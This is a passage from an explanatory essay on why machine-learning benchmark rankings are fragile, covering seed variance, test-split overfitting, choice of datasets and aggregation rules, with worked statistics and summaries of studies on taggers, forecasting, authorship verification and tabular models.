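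Averages can also hide runs that fail outright. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two widely used algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about a third of the sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, one algorithm failed in about 30% of runs, and these failures fell more than one standard deviation from the average. In the same paper, ordinary image classifiers varied much less between runs, so the number of runs needed in reinforcement learning is a poor guide for other areas.

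### Large models

The average scores of language models can be quite stable across runs of *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a language model benefits from training on artificial symbol sequences first. With 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and three seeds, the benefit was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points on an average of several benchmarks. On a grammar benchmark, however, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A single run would have given about the right average benefit but could have given the wrong direction for grammar.

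*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports an even smaller standard deviation, 0.1 points on an average of ten tests. To save money, its researchers repeated only the last tenth of training, with different data each time. Because the three runs shared the rest of their training, the standard deviation probably understates how much complete runs would vary. Even so, scores on one of the ten tests ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.

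Fine-tuning can be much less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Its accuracy did not improve, and for several weeks they blamed their training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration with three different seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions, a range of 7.7 points. This was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had tested, and they gave up five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one comparison, a 6.9-point difference between two recipes, because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

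Three runs are too few to say how often such a drop occurs. The standard deviation across them was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The low-scoring model also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so the gap in reasoning ability may be smaller than the gap in scores. Other results barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points reliably, and about 40 for 3.2 points, which they could not afford.

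Other fine-tuning experiments show large differences between seeds. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), five seeds gave a variance of 18.2 on one language task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. No seed was consistently better than the others, including the reputedly lucky 42. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI coding agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. Over three training seeds, most standard deviations were between one and three points. On programming problems, the model trained by Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 70.5 and the one trained by OpenAI's Codex averaged 63.9, but the Codex-trained model had a standard deviation of 6.9. The 6.6-point lead has a standard error of about 4.1, so three seeds are too few to tell which agent did better.

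Yuan and Zobel (2025) found the largest variation between training runs. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, they ran nine methods with 100 seeds on up to three text classification tasks. The results of older statistical methods hardly varied. For the neural language models, the standard deviation of F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was above 0.07 in nine of eleven cases, while researchers in the field have treated gains of less than 0.02 as progress.

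Yuan and Zobel did not tune the learning rate for each model, and better settings might have prevented some of the bad runs. They respond that tuning would amount to choosing a seed after seeing the results, but a lower learning rate can make training more stable for every seed. Their figures are better evidence about untuned models than about the carefully tuned ones in most published rankings.

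### What papers report now

Reporting practice differs between fields. According to Tanaka and Mahmood, many reinforcement learning papers now give confidence intervals for average performance across tasks, a change that Agarwal and colleagues called for. These intervals narrow as the number of runs grows, so they don't show how much individual runs differ. In text classification, Yuan and Zobel found that none of the papers they based their study on reported the effect of changing the seed. One of those papers ranked two models on a difference of 0.0132.

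Single runs are still normal in pretraining because repeating them is expensive. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) calls this "common practice" and varies the model size and other conditions instead. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports averages over three seeds and each method's best result, but no error bars. Both papers include a conference checklist, under which authors should state which sources of variation any error bars cover. Readers need this information to know whether a standard error of 0.19 points includes variation from the data split and tuning, or only from the seed.

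## Rankings based on one test split

Even if Cedar's inventors could average out all the randomness of training, their ranking would still depend on which 2,000 articles they used as test data. Even a new test set gives an imprecise measurement because it is finite. A test set that a field has reused for years can also start to favour methods that happen to suit its examples. More test examples make the measurement more precise, but researchers need new examples to find out whether the field has overfitted the old ones.

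### The precision of a test set

Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of all news articles of a certain kind. By the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, its measured accuracy on 2,000 such articles drawn at random has a standard error of 0.67 percentage points. About 95% of such test sets would put its accuracy between 88.7% and 91.3%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many articles. If a researcher measured two such models on separate test sets of this size, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.67 \approx 0.95$ points, so a one-point lead would be very weak evidence that the leading model is more accurate.

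Researchers can do better by scoring both models on the same articles and applying *McNemar's test*. The test uses only the articles that exactly one model labels correctly, because the others don't help to decide which model is better. Let $n_A$ be the number that only model A labels correctly, and $n_B$ the number that only model B does. If the two models are equally accurate on the kind of article being tested, each of these articles is equally likely to favor either model, so $n_A$ follows a binomial distribution with $n_A + n_B$ trials and success probability $1/2$.

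A one-point lead on 2,000 articles is a lead of 20 articles. If the models disagree on 100 articles, A must have won 60 of the disagreements and B 40. The two-sided p-value, which is the chance that a fair coin would give a division at least this uneven in either direction, is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=60}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.057.$$

This narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The same one-point lead can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how often the models disagree:

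| Disagreements | Only A correct | Only B correct | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 5 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.057 |
| 400 | 210 | 190 | 0.34 |

A common variant of the test, called *mid-p*, counts only half the probability of the exact result observed. For 60 against 40, it gives 0.046. Both versions are accepted, but they put this result on opposite sides of the threshold, so a ranking that depends on which side a result falls on has little value.

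Cedar leads Birch by ten articles on News. By the exact test, that lead is significant only if the two models disagree on 20 articles or fewer, which is unlikely when each gets more than 150 wrong. A reader can't work out the number of disagreements from the accuracies alone. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) point out that published results rarely contain enough information to run such tests. They also cite a survey of papers from 2017 in which most language researchers had not used an appropriate test.

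McNemar's test compares two trained models, so a significant result doesn't show that the winning method would win again after retraining. It also assumes that the test examples are independent. Words from the same newspaper article are not independent, so the test tends to give p-values that are too low for them.

### How a field can overfit a test set

A field can overfit a test set without anyone cheating. Suppose 20 teams each make a change that has no effect on a method's true accuracy, and each compares the result with the current best method on the same test set. At the 5% level, each change has about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one team finds an "improvement" would be $1 - 0.975^{20} \approx 40\%$. That team publishes, and its method becomes the baseline for the next 20 teams.

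Gorman and Bedrick argue that publishing habits make rankings based on one test split less reliable, because language researchers seldom publish experiments that fail to improve on the best score on the standard split. The risk of a misleading ranking is greatest on tasks where scores are already close to the maximum, because true differences between methods are small or absent. The most direct check is to collect a new test set in the same way as the old one, as researchers have done for ImageNet, but drawing new splits from the existing data takes less work.

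### Six taggers on twenty random splits

Gorman and Bedrick tried the less demanding check on *part-of-speech tagging*, in which a program labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They used a wiki page of state-of-the-art results to choose nine English taggers from 2000 to 2018 whose software and data were still available. Three failed to compile or run properly, leaving six.

Researchers usually compare English taggers on the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection of articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. The standard split dates from 2002 and uses sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for development and 22 to 24 for testing. On this split, Gorman and Bedrick matched the published accuracy exactly for two taggers and came close for the other four. The six taggers ranked in the same order as in the published results, and the difference between every pair was significant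 under the mid-p version of McNemar's test.

They then randomly split the same sentences 20 times, in roughly the same proportions, and trained and tested all six taggers on each split. They repeated both experiments on part of OntoNotes, which contains much of the same newspaper text with labels that a single experienced annotator had revised. The table compares each tagger with the next one up in the ranking, with leads in percentage points.

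| Comparison | Penn Treebank: lead on standard split | Penn Treebank: random splits with a significant lead | OntoNotes: lead on standard split | OntoNotes: random splits with a significant lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 of 20 | 0.57 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 0.30 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 0.28 | 20 of 20 |
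| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 0.48 | 20 of 20 |

The Stanford tagger's advantage over LAPOS was significant on the standard split of the Penn Treebank but on only one of the 20 random splits. Most of the other comparisons gave the same result on the random splits as on the standard one, and Flair consistently ranked first and TnT last.

The figure of 1 in 20 overstates how much the order changed, because Gorman and Bedrick required a clearer lead on the random splits than on the standard split. They applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests the threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.0025. Stanford was less accurate than LAPOS on only two of the 20 random splits of the Penn Treebank, but on 14 of the 20 for OntoNotes. The Penn Treebank results suggest that Stanford may have a very small lead there, and the OntoNotes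 results suggest that revising the labels was enough to remove it.

The size of a lead on the standard split did not reliably predict whether it would hold on random splits. Stanford's lead over LAPOS was larger than LAPOS's lead over Collins and NLP4J's lead over Stanford, but the two smaller leads were significant on nearly every random split. LAPOS and Collins are similar in design and may disagree on fewer words, which would make a small lead easier to detect. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if the standard split happened to suit the Stanford tagger.

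Gorman and Bedrick conclude that the Stanford result was "overfit to the standard split". Their experiment can't distinguish overfitting from luck, because an unused test set of the same size could also have favoured Stanford by chance. Telling the two apart would require newly labelled articles from the same newspaper. Either explanation would support their recommendation that anyone who claims a new state of the art should also test the method on several random splits, with a correction for the number of tests. They acknowledge that this can take substantial computing resources, as training Flair 20 times did.

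### Random splits or harder ones

In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) agree that language researchers have overfitted standard splits, but argue that random splits also make methods look better than they are. The case for random splits assumes that a collection of labelled text represents the text on which people will use the method. They reject this assumption because, they argue, users always bring text from outside the collection. They make the same objection to a later Bayesian comparison of taggers that Gorman co-wrote.

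In Gorman and Bedrick's results, all six taggers tended to score slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard split. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" appears 15 times in one training article and only once in the test data. Splitting the sentences at random puts parts of such an article in both the training and test data, so a tagger can learn the article's vocabulary in training and then be tested on the same words. Assigning whole articles at random would remove this advantage and still allow repeated splits.

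Søgaard and colleagues compared several ways of splitting data on seven language tasks. Besides random splits, they used *heuristic splits*, which train the model on shorter sentences and test it on roughly the longest tenth, and *adversarial splits*, which keep test examples as different as possible from training examples. Finding the most extreme split would take too much computation, so they approximated it by picking an example at random, using its nearest neighbours as the test set, and averaging over five such attempts. They also tested each model on new samples that a user would expect it to handle, such as articles from another news agency, tweets from the following day or headlines from a later year.

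For most of the tasks, the score is the share of a simple baseline's errors that a model removed. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the model removed 81% of errors on random splits, 71% on adversarial splits and 45% on new books. For part-of-speech tagging, the figures were 96.2%, 94.4% and 92.7%. Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks, and adversarial splits did so in four. Across tasks, the mean squared difference from the result on new samples was 0.030 for random splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits.

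Almost all of this average advantage for adversarial splits comes from two tasks, the one with swapped words and another that involves recognising which word a sentence contains. On the other five, results on the two kinds of split were about equally far from results on the new samples. Adversarial splits can also underestimate how well a model will do on new data. In emoji prediction, the model did worse than the baseline on adversarial splits but better than it on later tweets.

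Gorman and Bedrick compared taggers with each other, while Søgaard and colleagues mostly tested one model per task and looked at its absolute score. Showing that random splits overstate accuracy does not show that they produce wrong rankings, because a random split could raise every method's score equally.

Søgaard and colleagues give one example in which the order changed. They tested their tagger with and without a CRF layer, a component that chooses all the labels in a sentence together. On random splits the tagger did better with the layer (96.2% against 95.2%), but on the new sample it did significantly better without it (93.0% against 92.7%). They note that differences between annotators could explain their tagging results, since different people labelled the two collections. They don't report how the tagger without the layer did on adversarial splits, so the example doesn't show that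 an adversarial split would have given the right order.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific, because each kind of test data is suited to a different claim:

| Test data | Claim that a lead on these data can support |
|---|---|
| Standard split | One trained model is better on these examples, which the field may have overfitted |
| Repeated random splits | The method is better on data like the rest of the collection |
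| Adversarial splits | The method is better when test examples differ from training examples in the way the experimenter chose |
| New sample, collected in the same way | The lead does not come from reuse of the old test set |
| New sample from a later date or another source | The method is better after that particular change in the data |

Søgaard and colleagues prefer several independent test sets and recommend adversarial splits only when new data cannot be obtained. Gorman and Bedrick asked whether one tagger is better than another on a given kind of newspaper text, and random splits are a reasonable way to answer that question. For a claim about text from another source, neither random nor adversarial splits can replace a sample from that source.

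### Which split predicts the ranking on new data

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested how data splits affect the ranking of four models for *morphological segmentation*, which means dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They used data from 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. For each language, they first set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as a new test sample. They then split the remaining words into training and evaluation data, either at random or adversarially, and checked whether the models ranked in the same order on the evaluation data as on the new sample.

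| How the new sample was chosen | Rankings that matched: random splits | Rankings that matched: adversarial splits |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| To differ from the other words | 78.7% | 75.8% |

Random splits did slightly better in both cases, but whether the new words resembled the old ones mattered far more. Adversarial splits did not make rankings more likely to hold on unusual new words, where one would expect such splits to help most.

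The results for absolute scores were different. When the new sample was random, random splits predicted scores almost perfectly, while adversarial splits underestimated them. When the new sample was unusual, random splits overstated the F1 score by an average of 0.15 and adversarial splits by 0.09. Søgaard and colleagues' warning about optimistic scores therefore holds for changed data, but it doesn't apply to rankings in this experiment.

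Liu and Dorr compared models that were easy to rank in one respect, since the best model led the next by about 0.12 on average. They also counted a swap between two nearly equal models as agreement. Their new samples came from the same datasets as the training words because they could not find data from other sources for these languages. They don't claim that the result holds for other tasks.

Liu and Dorr also describe a 2023 study by Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux of speech recognition for five endangered languages with very little training data. The study favoured random splits over adversarial ones for assessing what a model can do. But it used one model per task and no new test samples, so it provides no evidence about which split ranks models correctly.

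### Two ways to test an air-pollution forecast

Forecasters can't divide their data at random, because a model would then learn from days after the ones it has to predict. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) studied two reasonable alternatives on forecasts of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. In a *static split*, the forecaster fits each model once, on the older data. In *rolling-origin* evaluation, the forecaster refits each model every month on all the data up to that point.

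Monahan and da Silva compared three models: one that repeats the latest value, a standard statistical model for time series, and a method that combines many decision trees. They ran both protocols at 425 European monitoring stations away from traffic and industry, and at 365 American ones. The models forecast PM10 one to seven days ahead, and both protocols tested them on the same forecast dates over the last two years of data. A station counted as a *winner swap* if the best model differed between the two protocols for at least four of the seven forecast lengths.

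| What changed | Winner swaps, Europe | Winner swaps, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Static split to rolling origin | 35.3% | 31.5% |
| End of the training data, by one or three months (static split) | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Refitting date, by 15 days (rolling origin) | 4.9% | 6.3% |

The last two rows show how often the winner changed when the protocol stayed the same and only a minor convention varied. Switching protocols changed the rankings much more. In Europe, the average Kendall's tau between the two protocols' rankings was about 0.2, compared with 0.77 after a change in the refitting date.

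The gap between the training and test periods seems to explain little of the disagreement between rankings. At the typical European station, the static models' training data ended 637 days before the test period, but when Monahan and da Silva extended the data up to the start of that period, the average disagreement hardly changed. The models could still have become outdated during the two years of testing.

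The rate of about one in three is not necessarily typical. When Monahan and da Silva finalized their procedure and applied it to European stations they had held back, the winner changed at 20.3% of stations away from traffic and industry and at 23.1% of stations near them. Comparing nine models instead of three creates more near-ties for first place. It raised the rate at the original European stations to 60.2%, but minor changes within a protocol then also changed the winner at more than a fifth of stations.

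Near-ties also affect rankings of three models. A statistical test found a difference in accuracy at only 83 of the 425 European stations, and rankings were more stable at those 83 than at the others. Each station also had only about 24 scored forecasts for each forecast length, because the protocols scored forecasts made at the start of each month. A different sample of test days was enough to reorder the models. In an earlier version of the check on refitting dates, the scored days changed as well, and the rankings moved almost as much as they did between protocols.

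The two protocols can rank different models first without either being wrong. The static split suits an agency that will fit a model once and use it for two years, while rolling-origin evaluation suits one that will refit it every month. A researcher who has used only one protocol has little basis for recommending a model to both agencies.

### Who wrote this text?

*Authorship verification* is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Many systems turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its style and then compare the lists. These systems can process only a limited amount of text at once. For longer documents, a researcher can cut off everything beyond the limit, or divide the document into chunks, process each one and average the results.

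In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tried both options with five systems on the same Dutch, Greek and Spanish texts. The scores below are the percentage chance that a system rates a pair of texts by the same author as more similar than a pair by different authors, so guessing would score 50.

| System | Cut off long texts | Rank | Average over chunks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
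| MSR | 67.5 | 1 | 69.4 | 4 |
| CISR | 60.3 | 2 | 70.1 | 2 |
| LUAR-MUD | 58.5 | 3 | 69.5 | 3 |
| StyleDistance | 58.4 | 4 | 72.4 | 1 |
| mStyleDistance | 56.9 | 5 | 59.9 | 5 |

MSR went from first place to fourth and StyleDistance from fourth to first. MSR was trained on many languages and StyleDistance on English, so the choice also determines whether multilingual training appears to help. Averaging over chunks is arguably fairer, since every system then uses the whole text. But with averaging, second, third and fourth place are within 0.7 points of each other, so their order means little.

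The choice of topics can also change the winner. Researchers put different topics in the training and test data so that a system can't succeed by recognising subject matter. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) used a large collection of fan fiction, in which a story's topic is the book, film or series it is based on. One split meant to separate topics had *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data. Sawatphol and colleagues call this kind of overlap *topic leakage*.

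In one study, researchers drew five random sets of 70 topics, divided each set into ten parts, and used each part in turn as test data. Of the two leading methods, one compared the frequencies of short letter sequences, and the other measured how well a compression program fitted to one text could predict the other text. The letter-sequence method had the better average rank on two of the five sets, the compression method did on two, and they tied on the fifth. Their overall scores, averaged over all five sets, were 0.927 and 0.926, so one would expect such reversals from two methods of equal quality.

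Sawatphol and colleagues propose choosing topics that differ as much as possible from one another. With 70 such topics, the average correlation between rankings on different test parts was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the random sets. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because their procedure yields only one set of topics for a given size, and with 100 topics the correlation was 0.84. On the 70 chosen topics, the letter-sequence method overtook the compression method, 0.926 to 0.913, mainly because the compression method did worse there. The compression method may have relied more on subject matter. If so, the new ranking is the better guide for texts on unfamiliar topics.

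Reversals can be much larger when the data themselves change. Wang's (2026) survey, *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, describes three systems for identifying a text's author. On a collection where authors wrote about the same topics throughout, a neural language model scored 0.87 and two systems based on hand-chosen features of style scored 0.69 and 0.64. On another collection, where the topics changed between training and test, the neural model scored 0.19 and the other two each scored 0.29. Anyone who used the first ranking to choose a system for the second collection would have picked the worst of the three. The two collections differ in more than their topics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the reversal.

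## Rankings based on a few datasets

Cedar beat Birch on both News and Reviews, which together contain 3,000 test examples. But these results provide only two observations, one per dataset, for judging whether Cedar is better at classifying text in general. Adding test articles to News would measure the difference on that dataset more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether Cedar also beats Birch on legal documents or medical notes.

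Write $\delta_d$ for Cedar's measured lead on dataset $d$:

$$\delta_d = \Delta + u_d + e_d.$$

One method's measured lead over another on dataset $d$ can be written as $\Delta + u_d + e_d$, where $\Delta$ is the average lead over all the kinds of data that the claim covers, $u_d$ is the true lead's deviation from that average on dataset $d$, and $e_d$ is the measurement error from the test examples, seeds and tuning. If the $k$ datasets are independent draws, the average measured lead has a standard error of $\sqrt{(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_e^2)/k}$, where $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of $u_d$ and $e_d$. If $\sigma_u$ is 2 points and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5, the standard error with three datasets is $\sqrt{4.25/3} \approx 1.19$ points. Unlimited test examples and training runs would reduce it only to $\sqrt{4/3} \approx 1.15$, while adding nine datasets would halve it to about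 0.60.

The *sign test* is the simplest test that treats datasets as the sample. It counts the datasets each method wins on and ignores the size of each lead. If neither method is better in general, each dataset is like a coin toss, so the chance that one method wins on all $k$ datasets is $2 \times (1/2)^k$.

| Datasets, all won by the same method | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
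| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

By this test, a method that wins on five out of five datasets just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, while six wins out of six pass it. Most of the papers that Liao and colleagues sampled used too few datasets to establish a general advantage this way, even if one method won on every dataset.

### Different tasks, different winners

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much the choice of tasks affects which model comes first. They used the scores of 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a popular benchmark of language understanding. They ranked the models by mean score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and nearly 60 of the 70 sets gave different orders for the top three.

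The number of winners doesn't measure how evenly the wins were distributed among them, and at least 49 of the 55 models never came first. Many of the models were also variations on the transformer, so one would expect close scores. However, two selections of four tasks have two tasks in common on average, so rankings on entirely separate tasks might disagree more.

Rankings of 32 image models also varied across the 19 tasks of a vision benchmark called VTAB. The tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene. A different model came first in each group. Kendall's tau between the single-task rankings and the overall ranking averaged about 0.60, and it was negative for some tasks. In reinforcement learning, Dehghani and colleagues compared seven methods that learn from recorded play, and the average across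 46 Atari games was 0.49. On average, then, about a quarter of the pairs of methods are in the opposite order in a single game's ranking and the overall ranking.

Such disagreements can be real, since one method may suit medical scans and another photographs. The overall winner then depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. In GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, seven of the eight tasks require a model to compare two pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues point out that this favours designs that process both texts together. Rankings of image classifiers have often carried over from one dataset to another. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, this stability does not extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models.

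Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, looked for similar weaknesses in ten public leaderboards for language, images, speech, video, tables and time series. Oh compared every pair among the top models, up to 20 per leaderboard, and checked three things about the one with the better mean score:

- It won on more than 60% of the datasets.
- Its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of its leads across datasets.
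- Nobody could reverse the order by removing a fifth of the datasets or fewer.

The leader failed at least one check in about 52% of the 1,702 comparisons. The rate ranged from 39% on MMLU, a 57-subject exam for language models, to 75% on a time-series leaderboard. A model can fail one of these checks and still be better on average, so the results weaken claims of broad superiority more than they weaken the ranking.

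The failure rate on MMLU was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57, and Oh concludes that adding similar tasks does not make a ranking more stable. But these checks would give much the same result regardless of the number of datasets. A method that wins 55% of the time will fail the first check with ten datasets or a thousand, although 550 wins out of 1,000 are much stronger evidence than a similar share of ten. Oh also applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which partly accounts for the size of each lead and which Demšar recommended for such comparisons in 2006. Differences were significant for 75% of pairs on MMLU, but for only 7% and 9% on the two leaderboards with eight datasets. More datasets do make a ranking more certain if they aren't near-copies of each other, but they don't make a small or inconsistent advantage any larger.

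### How aggregation decides the order

Even when researchers agree on the datasets, they still need a rule for combining the results. Here are invented accuracies for three methods:

| Dataset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 89 | 80 |
| 2 | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| 3 | 80 | 79 | 70 |
| 4 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| 5 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
| Mean score | 77.0 | 78.0 | 71.8 |

Leave C out for now. By *mean score*, B leads A by one point. By *pairwise wins*, A leads, because it beats B on three datasets and loses on two. By *mean rank*, A also leads:

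$$\text{A: } \frac{3 \times 1 + 2 \times 2}{5} = 1.4, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{5} = 1.6.$$

Now add C, which is last on the first three datasets and falls between B and A on the other two. A drops to third place on those two, and the mean ranks become

$$\text{A: } \frac{3 \times 1 + 2 \times 3}{5} = 1.8, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{5} = 1.6.$$

Adding a method C to a comparison of A and B can move B ahead of A in mean rank, even if A's and B's scores stay the same and C is worse than B on every dataset. Anyone who ranks by mean rank can therefore change the leader by choosing which weak methods to include.

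The other two rules don't have this problem but have others. Mean scores depend on the scale of each dataset, so if errors are in dollars on one dataset and in fractions of a point on another, the first will determine the ranking. Pairwise wins can form a cycle. If three datasets rank the methods A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three datasets.

*Social choice theory*, which studies how groups can combine the preferences of their members, explains why no rule based on ranks avoids every problem. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapted a famous theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Suppose a benchmark has at least three tasks and three models, and the tasks can rank the models in any way. No rule that uses only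 these ranks can always produce an overall ranking and also meet all of the following conditions:

- A model that is ahead of another on every task is also ahead overall.
- No single task determines the whole ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two against each other.

Mean rank violates the last condition, as the example with C shows. Pairwise wins satisfy it but sometimes produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

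The theorem proves that such failures can happen, but not that they are common, so Zhang and Hardt tested 18 existing benchmarks. HELM, a large evaluation of language models, ranks each model by how often it beats the others. When Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models and then added the rest, the order within that top fifth changed. For benchmarks that use mean scores, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. This keeps the models' expected order on that task but shrinks the gaps between their scores. In the example, randomising three quarters of the labels in datasets 4 and 5 would cut B's lead on each from four points to one, putting A ahead on mean score.

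Zhang and Hardt found that benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more about the ranking were also more sensitive to irrelevant changes. They measured sensitivity by the largest change in ranking they could produce, which probably overstates the instability a typical user would see.

The same difficulties arise when a benchmark combines several metrics. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and cycles of pairwise wins, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in 51. Since they searched for such cases, these counts show how widely the problem can occur but are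 weak evidence of how often a benchmark's users would run into it.

Gordienko and colleagues also identified conditions under which pairwise wins give a consistent ranking. One is that the models can be lined up, for instance from fastest to most accurate, so that each metric has a best point on the line and models rank lower on that metric the further they are from it. This held for every MMLU subject in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, suggest replacing mean scores with rules from social choice theory. Computing several rules takes almost no extra computation once the scores exist, and a lead that holds under all of them is more convincing than a lead under one.

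### Trees and neural networks on tabular data

Many practical datasets are tables, such as a bank's records with one row per customer. Researchers have long debated whether neural networks can do as well on such data as *gradient-boosted trees*, which combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To settle the question, researchers have assembled larger and larger collections of datasets. TabZilla, a 2023 benchmark, started with 196, and a 2024 study used 300.

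Many of these datasets were unsuitable. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. They removed duplicates, images stored as tables, data generated by a formula, and datasets that nobody had collected for a real prediction task. Only 13 of the 196 datasets and 39 of the 300 met their criteria. The rest were not necessarily all faulty, because they also excluded datasets for their size or licence. They found that benchmarks often used different versions of a dataset under the same name, so a method's scores in two papers might not be comparable.

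Ignoring time order can also distort a ranking. If a researcher randomly splits loan records from several years, a method that is good at finding similar rows from the same month may gain more than its rivals from training on later loans, and so rank higher. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) build on Rubachev and colleagues' criticism of inappropriate splits in tabular benchmarks. They found that a popular benchmark from 2022 included columns that revealed the value to be predicted. The first version of TabArena leaves out time-ordered data, so its ranking is a poor guide to choosing a method for next year's loans.

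Tschalzev and colleagues also re-examined TabZilla, which had narrowed 196 datasets to 36 that separated the methods well. On those 36 datasets, they tuned a simple neural network and XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, more thoroughly. The network then outperformed all 18 models in the original results, but the retuned XGBoost still did slightly better, with a mean rank of 1.8 against the network's 2.1.

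Better tuning also removed the apparent reasons for the differences. TabZilla had looked for dataset properties that could explain whether trees or networks did better. For the 36 datasets, its results showed a correlation of 0.73 between the number of rows per column and the gap between the best network and the best tree method. In the retuned results, the correlation was −0.02. A researcher who chose a method based on the original pattern would have been relying on an effect of poor tuning.

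Neither boosted trees nor neural networks came first in all of TabArena's comparisons. Erickson and colleagues tested 16 models, each with its default setting and up to 200 random ones. When they kept the best setting for each model, which is the usual practice, the boosted-tree method CatBoost ranked first. When they combined the predictions of several settings of the same model, the top three were TabM (a neural network), LightGBM (boosted trees) and RealMLP (a neural network), and CatBoost came fourth. On the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, TabPFNv2, a neural network pretrained to handle new tables, was clearly ahead.

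Some of TabArena's creators disclose that they also developed models on its leaderboard, including RealMLP and TabPFNv2. Hand's concern about inventors testing their own methods therefore applies, but Erickson and colleagues reduced it by working with the inventors of many rival models to choose those models' settings.

TabArena ranks models by *Elo*, a chess rating system that uses only wins and losses. If every model has run on every dataset, fitting the ratings to all the results at once ranks the models by total wins, which gives the same order as mean rank. The ranking is therefore open to the kind of reversal that C caused. Oh's analysis of TabArena used mean scores and found those rankings fragile too. For problems with two classes, removing six or fewer well-chosen datasets out of 30 would reverse 59% of the pairs among the top 20 entries.

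### Forecasting models that all came first

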